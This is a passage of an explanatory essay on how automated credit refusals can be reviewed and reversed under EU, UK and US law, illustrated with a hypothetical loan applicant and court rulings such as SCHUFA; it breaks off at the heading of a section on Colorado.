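# Reversing automated decisions in credit and finance after they are made

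## What it takes to reverse an automated credit decision

An automated credit decision is a decision about a person's loan, card or account that software makes and that takes effect without a human weighing the case. Lenders use such decisions to refuse applications, set prices and limits, and close accounts. Reversing one means replacing it with a different outcome after it has taken effect. European data protection law gives people a right to human review of many such decisions. Whether a review can change anything in practice depends on what the lender stored, who has the authority to act on it and how much has happened since.

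Suppose Ms Brandt asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 600, and she scores 574. Her score is low because her credit bureau, a firm that collects records of people's borrowing and supplies them to lenders, still lists an old debt as unpaid, although she has repaid it. If the bureau corrected the record, she would score 612.

### One application, from form to credit file

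The bank first gathers data. Most banks take income, housing and employment from the application form and credit history from a bureau, according to *Retail Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners from the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a roundtable and 13 interviews with 19 experts to describe how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Banks there also use what they know from the applicant's own account and get a score from an outside agency, usually Schufa. Some facts are already lost at this stage. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay that would comfortably support him for the ten months until his pension began. The rating system could not take this into account and treated him as having no income.

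The next step is the score. The US deposit insurer's manual for examining credit card lenders describes the classic method in a chapter that dates from 2007 (FDIC, 2024). A modeller takes a sample of past accounts, finds the characteristics that best separate good payers from bad ones, and assigns points to each possible answer. The applicant's points add up to the score. Newer models use more complicated arithmetic, but an error in the bureau's report still makes the score wrong, and the manual warns that the effect can be substantial. For Ms Brandt, the effect is 38 points. Scores commonly use both past payment behaviour and current debt, so a repaid debt that the bureau lists as unpaid can count against her in both.

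The software then compares the score with the cut-off, the score below which the bank refuses credit. Managers set the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the added losses, and they change it when the economy or their strategy changes. Some banks instead set a band of scores and send everyone inside it to a human. If Ms Brandt's bank had used a band from 570 to 630, a person would have looked at her application before any refusal.

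The same error can also affect the policy rules that banks apply alongside the cut-off. To judge whether an applicant can afford a loan, banks add up monthly debt payments, but bureau data often lack the monthly figure. Many banks estimate it, for example at 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the outstanding balance, according to the OCC handbook. For every €1,000 that Ms Brandt no longer owes, such a rule would add €15 to €25 to her estimated monthly debt payments. Correcting only her score later would leave those payments overstated.

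The process produces one of four results: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve or a recommendation to refuse. Staff see only the recommendations. Software decides the other cases alone, more clearly than at any other point in the cycle. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, and the OCC adds that managers generally prefer this because it is cheaper.

German practice looks different, at least formally. The bank's system shows a green, yellow or red light. Green tells front-desk staff that they should generally approve and red that they should refuse, while yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. The experts whom Züger and colleagues interviewed insisted that people make the decisions. Their accounts are good evidence that staff have discretion but weaker evidence of how much they use it, since ten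 of the 19 experts worked for lenders and the study did not count departures from a red light. A human signature is also little evidence on its own that a person weighed the case, because a clerk can pass on a red light without looking at the case. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

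Ms Brandt's bank refuses automatically and sends her a notice. If it had approved her, German law would have required it to give her extensive information before the contract and to put the contract in writing, and only then would it have paid out. Software would have continued to score her afterwards. The FDIC describes how card lenders use scores on existing accounts to cut rates or waive fees for some customers and raise them for others. Customers don't apply for rate increases, so they aren't waiting for an answer and may not notice that a decision was made.

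The lender then reports the loan and the payments on it to a credit bureau, where the data feeds into the next lender's score. Scores also commonly take into account applications for new credit, which can include refused ones. If Ms Brandt reacts to the refusal by applying to three other banks, those applications may count against her.

### Override and reversal

An override happens earlier than a reversal, when a staff member departs from the software's recommendation before the decision becomes final. Lenders call it a low-side override when they lend to someone below the cut-off score and a high-side override when they refuse someone above it. The employee usually knows something the score leaves out, such as severance pay. TechDispatch calls the interval before an output takes effect the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm.

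The European Banking Authority's lending guidelines, as restated in the Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, call for banks that use automated models to include overrides and escalation procedures in their regular decision process. The FDIC tells examiners to expect considerable caution in overriding a scoring system that works well, since a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. When a refusal is automatic, no one has the chance to override it before it is issued, so any later change is a reversal.

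The worry about weakened cut-offs applies only to some reversals. Lending to Ms Brandt at 574 would have been a low-side override, an exception to the bank's own policy, but with her data corrected she scores 612 and qualifies under the bank's rules. The man with the severance pay has a harder case. His data may be accurate as far as the form goes, so a reviewer who wants to change his result must argue that the rules fit him badly, and supervisors tell banks to limit that kind of judgement. Reviewers probably find it much easier to correct a fact than to disagree with a model.

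### What a reversal changes

People use "reversing" a credit decision to mean at least three things. In Ms Brandt's case, the bank might reopen her application and grant the €8,000. The credit bureau might mark the old debt as repaid. Or someone might remedy the harm the refusal caused her, for instance by reimbursing the extra interest she paid on a more expensive loan elsewhere.

Each can happen without the others. If the bureau corrects its file but the bank leaves the refusal standing, Ms Brandt has better prospects next time, but she has to apply again, perhaps at a higher rate or against a higher cut-off. That is recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a better decision in future, and it leaves the old decision in place. Alternatively, a bank employee might accept her proof of repayment and lend her the money, but if nobody tells the bureau, the next lender's software refuses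 her over the same debt. In neither case does she get back the interest she has already paid to someone else.

Strictly speaking, a credit decision is reversed only when the same application gets a new outcome. This narrow definition is useful because a firm can truthfully report that it "resolved" a complaint when it only corrected a record.

### Why review may come afterwards

The European Commission accepted early in its work on AI that software may act before a person steps in, even if the best time to step in is before the decision. A footnote in its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines "human-in-the-loop" as human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, "which in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". The footnote also describes two looser arrangements. In one, people intervene in the system's design and monitor its operation. In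 the other, they oversee its activity as a whole and decide when to use it, which can include keeping the ability to override a decision.

Züger and colleagues leave out the qualifier "in many cases" and take the Commission to be advising against human-in-the-loop oversight in general, but the main text of the 2019 document lists it as one acceptable approach among others. The Commission did not explain the remark, though in consumer lending the obvious explanation is volume and cost. The Commission also said that the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

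A year later the Commission applied the idea to credit. Its 2020 White Paper on how the EU might regulate AI listed several possible forms of human oversight. A human would have to approve the refusal of an application for social security benefits before it took effect. Software could refuse a credit card application with immediate effect, provided that a human could review the refusal afterwards. The list also included a stop button for driverless cars and limits built into a system's design.

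These were options for consultation and were not binding. Later review was not a new idea either, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already let people ask for human intervention and contest certain automated decisions. The White Paper added a distinction between benefits and credit cards. It said that the right form of oversight depends on the system's use and possible effects, but it did not explain why it put credit cards in the category it did. The most likely reason is that being refused a card does less damage and the damage is easier to repair. That is surely true for many applicants, but it is an assumption about what happens after the refusal, and the case for late review depends heavily on it.

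### Four conditions

A late review can overturn the decision to refuse Ms Brandt credit only if four things go right.

**She has to learn of the decision and object.** TechDispatch points out that people do not always know that software made a decision about them. Ms Brandt at least receives a refusal, but she also needs to connect it with a debt she believes she settled. The banking experts in the German study thought that consumers know too little about which criteria count, both in general and in their own case. A bank's reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that it changes on review, also leaves out everyone who does not object. If a bank wrongly refuses 100 people, ten of them object and the bank changes eight of those decisions, its reversal rate is 80 percent, but 92 wrong refusals still stand.

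**Someone has to be able to reconstruct the decision.** The reviewer needs a record of the inputs, model version, rules, output and reasons as they stood on the day of the decision. With that record, the bank can rerun the old model on the original data and then on the corrected data, and see the score rise from 574 to 612. If the score came from a scoring agency, the bank may have little more than the number. The FDIC notes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas and assumptions. A new score from the agency is an imperfect substitute because it will also reflect any other changes to her file since she applied.

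**A reviewer has to be able and willing to change the result.** TechDispatch takes four requirements for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to depart from the system's output, and intentions that fit the role. When Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into categories of support, advisers could formally change a category, but they were short of time and guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The paper is mainly about oversight before a decision takes effect, so its requirements only partly apply to later review. A later reviewer may have more time, but to reverse a decision they have to contradict an answer their employer has already given to a customer.

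**The effects must still be reversible.** A week after the refusal, the bank can still make the loan. Three months later, Ms Brandt may have signed a more expensive contract elsewhere or done without whatever the €8,000 was for, so an approval would no longer give her what she asked for. The Commission's 2019 document called for unintended consequences to be reversible "where possible", which implies that sometimes they will not be. The same limit applies to mistaken approvals, because by the time the bank discovers the error, the borrower has a contract and has probably spent the money.

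## The right to human review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Ms Brandt's bank refused her application without anyone looking at it. In the EU, she can use two laws to have a person review it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, and a new consumer credit directive has let borrowers ask the lender for a review since 20 November 2026. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced the article on automated decisions in February 2026. None of these laws entitles her to the €8,000, even if the review shows that the bank was wrong.

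### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software alone makes a decision about a person and the decision has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Ms Brandt's case clearly falls under Article 22.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban on such decisions, although it is worded as a right not to be subject to them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a firm can breach the article even if the person affected never invokes it. Ms Brandt's bank therefore needed a legal ground before it let software decide, even if she had not objected in advance.

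The GDPR recognises three grounds for fully automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Lenders usually rely on the contract ground. Whether a loan decision needs to be automated is debatable, since bank clerks made these decisions for decades. A bank that handles thousands of applications a day has a stronger case for automation than one that handles fifty.

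A firm that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision instead, the CJEU requires that law to provide the same rights. In Ireland, for example, when an enactment authorises an automated decision, section 57 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the organisation to let the person make representations, ask for human intervention and ask to appeal, unless the decision grants what the person asked for.

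Article 22 doesn't specify who should review a decision, what material the reviewer should see or what would justify changing it. Under the GDPR's general rule for such requests, the firm has a month to respond and can extend that by two more months, but it may respond only that the refusal stands.

The word "solely" also lets a lender avoid the duty to review decisions afterwards by putting a person in the process beforehand. If a bank employee weighs the case before the bank refuses, Article 22 no longer applies, and neither does the right to a later review under it. This is reasonable if the employee really decides. But if the employee only passes on the system's refusal, the decision is in effect automated, as TechDispatch argued, and Ms Brandt would have to show this from outside the bank.

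### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau Schufa had supplied negative information about her. The woman, called OQ in the court papers, asked Schufa to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. Schufa gave her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

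OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that Schufa's software calculated the score. The effect on the borrower was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

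The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would owe no explanation because it had not made a decision. The lender could not give one either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculated the score.

The outcome depends heavily on how banks use scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out. The CJEU takes such facts from the national court and does not investigate them itself. The national court's account is hard to reconcile with the interviews by Züger and colleagues, whose German banking experts insisted that people decide. Both accounts could be true if analysts use their discretion on middling scores and nobody questions the very low ones. Ms Brandt's rights against a scoring agency therefore depend on how much weight her bank gave the score, which she cannot observe.

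Suppose the 574 came from her credit bureau and the bank only compared it with its cut-off of 600. Under the ruling, the bureau made an automated decision about her, so she can ask for a person at the bureau to intervene. That person can mark the old debt as repaid and recalculate the score as 612. They can't lend her €8,000, and the ruling does not oblige the bank to reconsider her application when the score changes.

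An employee of the bank can lend her the money but sees only her score. The bank's automatic refusal is probably a second decision under Article 22, since it matches the example in the preamble. If so, she has rights against both firms, but she needs to go to the bureau first, because a bank that reviews her case before the score is corrected will find 574 again. She waits two months if each firm takes the full month, and six if both extend their deadlines. The CJEU closed the gap in legal protection for explanations, but correcting the score and making the loan are still up to different firms.

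The ruling also raised the question of whether an agency may calculate scores at all, since Article 22 bans automated decisions that have no legal ground. The agency has no loan contract with the borrower, but it might argue that the borrower's contract with the bank is enough, because the article refers to a contract with "a" data controller (an organisation that decides how and why personal data is used). The Wiesbaden court looked instead to section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, but doubted that it was adequate because it regulated how firms use scores and not how agencies create them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was adequate, and warned that a national law could not authorise profiling that breached the rest of the GDPR.

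Section 31, as quoted by the CJEU, contained rules that a borrower could check. A score had to be based on demonstrably relevant data and a recognised statistical method, and it could not use addresses alone. An agency's score could count an unpaid debt only in certain circumstances, such as when a court had confirmed the debt in a final judgment or the debtor had expressly acknowledged it. It could also count a debt that the debtor had not contested after at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks old, and a warning that a credit bureau might take the debt into account.

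Ms Brandt's old debt would fail these rules because they cover only money that a person still owes, and a reviewer could confirm from a bank statement that she no longer owes it. Someone who had disputed a bill from the start could also object if the creditor had only reminders to rely on. Rules like these give a reviewer a much firmer basis for a decision than a general complaint that a score is unfair.

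### What the firm has to explain

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU addressed this in a case about a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the scoring agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. The court found that telling CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had been given "equal weighting" was not enough for her to understand the score. The judgment was final, but the agency told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. Puzzlingly, the information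 she had received by then suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The Viennese court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own score.

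In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the explanation of an automated decision exists mainly to let the person express a view and contest it. The firm must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that the Viennese court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result.

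A counterfactual explanation would help Ms Brandt. If the bureau told her that she would have scored 612 had it listed the old debt as repaid, she would know what to dispute and what evidence to send. Such an explanation would help the man with the severance pay much less. The bank could truthfully tell him that it would have approved him if he had a regular monthly income, but he already knows that he has none. He objects that the system ignores the money he does have. A counterfactual identifies an input that mattered, but it does not show whether the input was right or whether the rule was sensible.

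People have a separate right to see their data, which lets them check the inputs. The CJEU distinguished this from the right to an explanation, and Ms Brandt should use both. She can also ask the bureau to correct the entry, and she can claim compensation if the breach has caused her damage.

A firm that kept no record of a decision can describe how its system generally works, but it can't reliably explain what was "actually applied" to one applicant two years ago. The CJEU didn't spell out this consequence of the wording. CK's case came close to this situation, and the judges held that if the agency's real profile of her differed from the result it had communicated, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real profile.

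Dun & Bradstreet Austria had also relied on trade secrecy, but a firm can no longer refuse an explanation on that ground alone. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU found it incompatible with the GDPR.

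The right to an explanation is a real gain for borrowers, but the explanation can come too late to be of much use to someone who needs a loan. CK, who had been refused a phone contract, won her first case in October 2019, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years later.

### The new right to a review by the lender

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) regulates lending as a contract with a consumer, whereas the GDPR regulates it as a use of personal data. The directive's rules on review suit credit better than the GDPR's. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. EU directives take effect through national laws, so Ms Brandt would rely on the German law, and details may vary between countries.

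Article 18(8) gives consumers a three-part right to human intervention by the lender. The lender must clearly explain the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers may give their own view, and they may request a review of both the assessment and the decision on whether to grant the credit.

The Directive's right to review applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when the decision rests "solely" on it. If a German bank's system shows a yellow light and a risk analyst reads the file and refuses the application, Article 22 doesn't apply to the bank's decision, because a person made it. The Directive still applies, because software calculated the rating that the analyst used. Few lenders assess consumers without software today,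 so almost every refused applicant should be able to ask for a review. They don't have to prove that the analyst simply followed the software's rating, or that the refusal affected them significantly.

The Directive also eases the problem left by the SCHUFA judgment. The lender, which has the power to make the loan, must provide the explanation and the review even if another firm calculated the score. It still needs to learn from the agency what went into the score, and the article gives it no power to demand that information. A sensible lender will now require the agency to disclose it under their contract.

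Article 18 helps meet two of the conditions for a reversal. When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer without delay and, where applicable, mention the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. This makes people more likely to object. The lender must also document its assessment procedures and keep the information it used on income, expenses and other circumstances. This gives a later reviewer the inputs, but the article does not mention the model version or calculation steps needed to reproduce the score.

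Other parts of the article give consumers grounds for a challenge. The information the lender uses must be relevant and accurate, and the lender must verify it appropriately. It may not come from social networks or include sensitive data such as health records. The lender also may not base the assessment exclusively on the consumer's credit history, so if Ms Brandt's bank had looked only at her bureau file, she could object even if every entry were correct.

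The text is less detailed about the review itself. It sets no deadline, doesn't describe the reviewer's authority and doesn't require reasons for the outcome. The better reading is that a lender can't refuse a review, because the text gives consumers the right to "request and obtain" human intervention and, in the same sentence, defines the review as part of it. A lender might try to argue otherwise because consumers may "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review.

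#### Does a successful review oblige the bank to lend?

Article 18(8) gives consumers a right to have the decision reviewed but leaves the result to the lender. If the reviewer accepts Ms Brandt's proof, corrects the assessment and finds that she qualifies, the bank can still refuse her if it has meanwhile raised its cut-off to 620. Nothing in Article 18 prevents this. A bank that did this regularly would face awkward questions, but it would still have carried out the required review.

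The Directive allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations in the agreement. A sympathetic reviewer therefore can't approve Ms Brandt while her assessment still indicates that she is unlikely to repay. The reviewer must first change the assessment, which requires a reason. In her case, the reason is a factual error. For the man who had severance pay, the reviewer would have to conclude that money in the bank is good evidence that he can pay for ten months. The Directive supports that conclusion because it lists financial assets among the information that a lender may consider.

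Although a consumer can ask to reopen a wrongful refusal, a mistaken approval generally binds the lender. Once the lender has concluded the agreement, it may not cancel it or change it to the consumer's detriment because it carried out the credit assessment incorrectly, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. This seems right, because the lender was in a better position to avoid the error.

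The review right probably does not cover a lender's decisions about existing accounts. Article 18 applies to the assessment made before a credit agreement or a significant increase in the amount of credit. If software cuts a card's limit or closes an account, the customer has to rely on Article 22, which has stricter conditions and is less specific about what the firm must do.

### The AI Act and the proposal to amend the GDPR

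Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The Act classifies most AI systems for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person made using the system's output.

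Article 86 of the AI Act adds little for Ms Brandt because it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and the consumer credit directive now does. It may matter more to someone whose mortgage application a bank has refused, especially if an employee made the final decision. But it does not give people a right to contest a decision or have it reviewed.

It is also not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU has postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties as part of a package to simplify its digital laws, and it adopted the AI part of that package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so lenders and borrowers could disagree about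 whether borrowers can use it yet.

The package may also change Article 22. It originated in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 (outlined in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, Rijo, 2026). The Commission wanted to state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would settle the dispute over decisions that a clerk could have made in favour of the banks. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

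The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law and the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), both list the main GDPR changes in that position, but neither mentions Article 22. This suggests the article was not a major issue, but it doesn't show whether the Council kept the Commission's wording.

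Both summaries mention simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, which could affect people who use their right of access to find out why a lender refused them. In late November, negotiations still depended on the European Parliament adopting its own position. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### The United Kingdom allows the decision and regulates the challenge

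The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A refusal from January 2026 therefore still falls under the old Article 22.

Article 22A defines the decisions in question as those with legal or similarly significant effects in which no person was meaningfully involved. Article 22B still tightly restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. For other data, a lender no longer needs to show that automation was necessary for a contract, that a law authorised it or that the customer consented, and can rely on other legal bases, including its own legitimate interests. In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every such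 decision, and Article 22D allows ministers to add to them by regulation.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out how those safeguards should work in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The ICO uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for recommendations.

If a British lender had refused Ms Brandt, it would have to give her information about the decision in her case. A general description of its scoring system in a privacy notice would not be enough. For a loan, the ICO suggests that a person might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also say whether data from another organisation influenced the result, which would point Ms Brandt to her credit bureau. It would also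 have to tell her how to challenge the decision, and the ICO recommends doing this when the lender tells her about the refusal.

She can then make representations, which means giving her side and adding anything the lender missed, in her case proof of repayment. The ICO lets firms adapt the process to their circumstances. One factor it lists is how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects of a decision within a certain time. A lender that takes this factor seriously would review a decision about an urgent loan faster than one about a higher card limit.

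Next, a person must review the decision and be able to change it. The ICO distinguishes this "human intervention" from "human involvement", which happens before a decision and can take it outside the rules. The reviewer should have the authority and discretion to alter the outcome, understand the system's limitations, see all the data the software used, and consider the new evidence. Confirming only that the software applied the cut-off correctly would not be enough, because Ms Brandt doesn't dispute that 574 is below the cut-off of 600.

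The lender should record how the reviewer considered the case. It should also monitor review results across all customers, since frequent changes to decisions may indicate a problem with the system. The draft recommends, rather than requires, that the reviewer have authority and access to the data and that the lender record the review. However, the lender must offer a review that could change the decision, and it would struggle to show that it had done so without following most of this advice.

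The lender must act on a request for human review without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. If the request is complex or the person has made several, the lender can take two further months, but it must explain the extension to the person within the first month. Three months may be adequate for a dispute about a credit limit, but it is too long for someone who needs a loan to replace a broken boiler.

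#### Why spot checks do not count

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a lender cannot replace human intervention with weekly staff checks on a sample of automated refusals. The person affected must be able to start the review after learning about the decision, and spot checks happen without them.

If the lender spot-checks one refusal in a hundred, it is unlikely to check Ms Brandt's. Even if it does, the checker will see a consistent file, with an unpaid debt on the bureau report, a score of 574 and a correctly applied cut-off. The evidence of the mistake is in her bank statements, which the lender will see only if she has a chance to send them. Spot checks are useful for finding faults that affect many customers, but they are poor at finding mistakes that only the customer knows about.

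#### The draft is still a draft

The ICO consulted on its guidance on automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in the summer that the final text would be published that season, but it was not. The ICO's list of planned guidance, *Technology*, later gave the date as winter 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming".

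The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. Lenders must already comply with Articles 22A to 22D, but the details about reviewers and records could still change.

#### Did people lose a protection?

The UK government describes the new rules as a "more permissive framework" in its guidance page *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and says the data protection changes will make the rules simpler for organisations and encourage innovation while keeping standards high. The page gives little further argument, but there is a reasonable case for the changes. Many automated decisions are approvals, or refusals that a person would also have made. A lender that can automate them without first finding an exception saves time and legal fees, and customers who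 disagree can still get a human review. The ICO has described the change as one from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

Critics, including the Open Rights Group, argue that people have lost a protection. Their best argument follows from the CJEU's reading of the old article as a ban. A ban protects even people who never complain, because the firm has to justify the automated decision before making it, whereas a right of challenge protects only those who find out, understand what went wrong and have the energy to object.

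British borrowers have lost less protection in consumer credit than the change in the law suggests. Lenders could already automate refusals under the contract exception, and a wrong refusal already stood until someone challenged it. Borrowers have also gained a right to information about the individual decision, which Article 22C requires the lender to provide without waiting for a request. The old Article 22 listed human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest, but not this information.

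The critics have a stronger point about scoring agencies. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an agency whose scores largely determine refusals needs a legal ground for an automated decision, which is hard to find without a contract with the borrower or a specific law. UK courts may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it, since it came after the UK left the EU. Even if they did, an agency could now defend its scoring as a legitimate interest and would no longer need an exception to a ban, though it would owe people the safeguards in Article 22C.

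## Reasons, corrected data and reconsideration in the United States

US federal law lets refused borrowers find out why the lender refused them and have a credit bureau investigate data they believe is wrong, but it does not give them a right to have a person review the decision. The two procedures come from different statutes, and a refusal can stand even after the bureau corrects every error in its file. Colorado has passed a law that connects the two procedures for decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

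### The lender's reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender can either include its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them. An applicant who is told only of this right has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2011).

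The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal but does not set how many they must give. The CFPB does not let a lender give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough data to decide. In 2023 the agency told lenders that the same duty applies when they use complex algorithms, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023) reported. Lenders had to give the actual reason even if it would surprise or anger the applicant, and could not tick the closest item on the CFPB's sample form if it did not reflect that reason.

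Suppose Ms Brandt had applied to an American bank with the same cut-off of 600. A good notice would name the unpaid debt on her bureau report, so she would know what to dispute. She might not learn that correcting this entry would raise her score to 612, because the notice would give the principal reasons for the refusal rather than a counterfactual explanation.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, but apparently not the rules on notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July. The agency removed liability for disparate impact (neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, a critic of the rule, lists the same three in *CFPB Guts Core Equal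 Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). Applicants therefore still get their reasons, but if the reason is a neutral rule that mostly excludes one ethnic group, the CFPB now takes the view that ECOA offers no claim.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the stated reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Congress extended the time applicants have to sue from two years to five, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender can therefore lawfully destroy the file almost three years before the deadline to sue.

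### Disputing the data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit bureaus, the firms that supply them with data and the lenders that use their reports. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must give them a notice under this law as well. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the ECOA notice makes the lender's decision transparent and helps expose discrimination, while the FCRA notice is meant to inform people that the refusal was based on negative information. They then have 60 days to obtain more details about that information.

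When a couple applies together, the notices can also go to different people. The lender need only send the ECOA notice to the primary applicant. Under the FCRA, it must notify everyone whose credit report led to the refusal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025). This makes sense because only the person with the bad entry is likely to know whether it is wrong.

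Ms Brandt would dispute the old debt with the bureau, which generally has 30 days to correct it or tell her why it has ended its investigation. Neither the bureau nor the firm that supplied the data has to take her word for it. Cristina Pullen, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that this makes disputes difficult for people who pay in cash or have lost their records. Ms Brandt has bank statements, so she should be able to support her claim.

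Pullen also writes that bureaus commonly dismiss disputes as "frivolous" unless people prepare them meticulously, and that automated systems can keep people repeating the same steps. A nurse whose file contained another person's information received seven identical letters asking for more proof. She sued and won $18.4 million in punitive damages. Her case does not show how common such failures are.

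### Corrected data, same refusal

Even if the bureau corrects the entry and Ms Brandt's score rises to 612, neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires the bank to reconsider her application. The bank applied its policy to the report it had received, which is generally enough under both laws if it did not discriminate and sent the required notices.

Regulation B comes closest to addressing the problem in its rules on incomplete applications. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that asks for missing information and receives it after the deadline may process the application or require a new one. The lender also has this choice after a refusal, as would be expected given that it has it before making a decision.

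Ms Brandt will probably have to apply again, which gives her recourse but does not reverse the first decision. If everyone uses the full time allowed, she waits 30 days for the first decision, 30 for the bureau and 30 for the second decision.

This hardly matters for many borrowers. A bank that wants customers who score 612 will be willing to lend to her, and a new application may be quicker than a formal review. It matters more if the bank has since raised its prices or its cut-off. It also matters if the bank closed someone's account, because a new account may not have the old terms.

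### Colorado connects the correction to the decision

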